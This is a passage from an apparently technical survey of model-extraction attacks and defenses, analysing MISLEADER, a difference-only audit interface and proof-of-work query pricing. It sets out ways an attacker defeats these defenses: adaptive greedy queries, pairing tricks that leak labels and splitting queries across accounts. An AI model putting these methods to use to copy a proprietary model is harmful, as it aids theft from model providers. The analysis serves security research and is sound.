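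The theorem assumes that the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as the provider's data. Even then, it guarantees only that the defense's performance on the training inputs is close to its performance in general, whether good or bad. The objective also doesn't limit the number of queries. If the attacker can use the same network architecture as the provider, the best copy matches the deployed model exactly, and the term that should penalize copying drops to zero.

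The second theorem concerns attackers who generate their own inputs. It bounds the difference between a copy's error on generated inputs and its error on real ones by a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. Cheng and colleagues take this as a reason to push the distributions apart. But a larger upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger error, because a perfect copy has no error on either distribution, however far apart they are.

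In the experiments, an attack that used generated images and full probabilities produced a copy of a CIFAR-10 model. The copy was 87% accurate without a defense and 41% accurate against MISLEADER. An attack that used only labels still produced a copy with 71% accuracy against MISLEADER, compared with 85% without a defense. The defended model was slightly more accurate than the original, so honest customers did not lose accuracy.

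The NP-completeness result comes from research on auditing models for discrimination. Ajarra and Basu want an auditor to measure bias without learning enough to copy the model. With two groups, the auditor submits one person from each, and the server returns only the difference between the two decisions: 1, 0 or −1. The difference is always 0 for both a model that approves everyone and a model that rejects everyone, so the auditor can't tell them apart, as it could with labels.

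Ajarra and Basu consider a finite list of candidate models and a list of allowed queries. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most $B$ queries distinguishes every pair of candidates, so no efficient method solves every case unless P equals NP. They present this result as a proof that recovering a model from such queries is hard.

An attacker doesn't need the smallest set, though. It can keep adding the query that separates the most pairs of candidates not yet separated. For 1,000 candidates, a standard result on covering problems guarantees that this rule uses at most about 14 times the smallest number of queries. The attacker can also choose each query after seeing the last answer, and it only has to separate the model on the server from the other candidates. The theorem therefore sets no minimum number of queries.

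The interface protects the model less than it seems to. Suppose the server returns 1 for Adam and Beth, meaning it approves Adam and rejects Beth. The attacker can then pair Adam with any other woman and get her label from the difference, or pair Beth with any other man to get his. So after one nonzero answer, the attacker can learn one person's label with every query. Ajarra and Basu fix the rule for pairing people before the audit starts, which would block this attack, but only if the server enforces the rule.

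### Charging for answers in computing time

A provider might settle for making theft require more computation. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that makes customers solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The server sends a string, and the customer has to find an ending that makes the string's hash start with $k$ zeros. A hash function scrambles any text into a fixed number of bits, and nobody knows a better way to solve the puzzle than trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. The server checks the solution with a single computation. All answers remain correct, so $u = 0$.

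The difficulty of the puzzle depends on how much information a customer seems to have extracted. The provider trains 50 or 250 separate models on its own data and has them vote on each query. If they disagree, the query counts as more revealing. The server compares the customer's running total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries, and the puzzle time grows exponentially with the excess. At the setting used in the experiments, the time doubles with every 93 units of excess.

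Dziedzic and colleagues aimed to keep an ordinary customer's total time within twice the original, and they reported an increase of up to 100 times for attackers. The table shows four cases for a CIFAR-10 model with 95.6% accuracy.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, random real inputs | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
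| Photos from another collection | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Real inputs, plus as many unlabeled ones for training | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

The attacker with photos from another collection waits 174 times as long. The attacker in the last row, who has inputs like the provider's own, makes the best copy with the fewest queries and waits about 23% longer, the same increase an honest customer sees. The puzzles can't slow this attacker more than an honest customer because the queries are ordinary. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defense and pick real inputs that the vote would rate as least revealing, and these attackers waited as long as an ordinary customer. An honest customer with unusual inputs, however, would face delays like those of the attacker with photos from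 another collection.

Even the 174-fold increase amounts to a day on one computer, which costs $24 at a dollar an hour. Human labels for 30,000 such images would cost over $1,000 at the prices Shafran and colleagues used. An attacker can finish sooner by spreading the puzzles over many machines.

Splitting the queries across accounts takes even less computing time, because the puzzle time grows exponentially with each account's excess. An excess of 930 units on one account multiplies the puzzle time by about a thousand, while ten accounts with 93 units each only have theirs doubled. Tang and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 against all defenses that track information per user, including this one, but didn't test it. Dziedzic and colleagues had suggested setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, regardless of who sends it, and left this for future work.

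To certify a cost, the provider would have to prove that every learner in $\mathcal{A}$ that reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability above $\delta$ spends at least some amount $W$. Tests on eight attacks don't prove this, but a flat price per answer would guarantee a minimum cost wherever a lower bound on queries exists. For the classifier with 64 inputs, and under the assumptions of the counting bound, an attacker who wants more than a 5% chance of 90% agreement needs at least 107 answers. To guarantee that such a copy costs at least $10,000, the provider would have to attach about $93 of work to every answer, and honest customers would pay this too.
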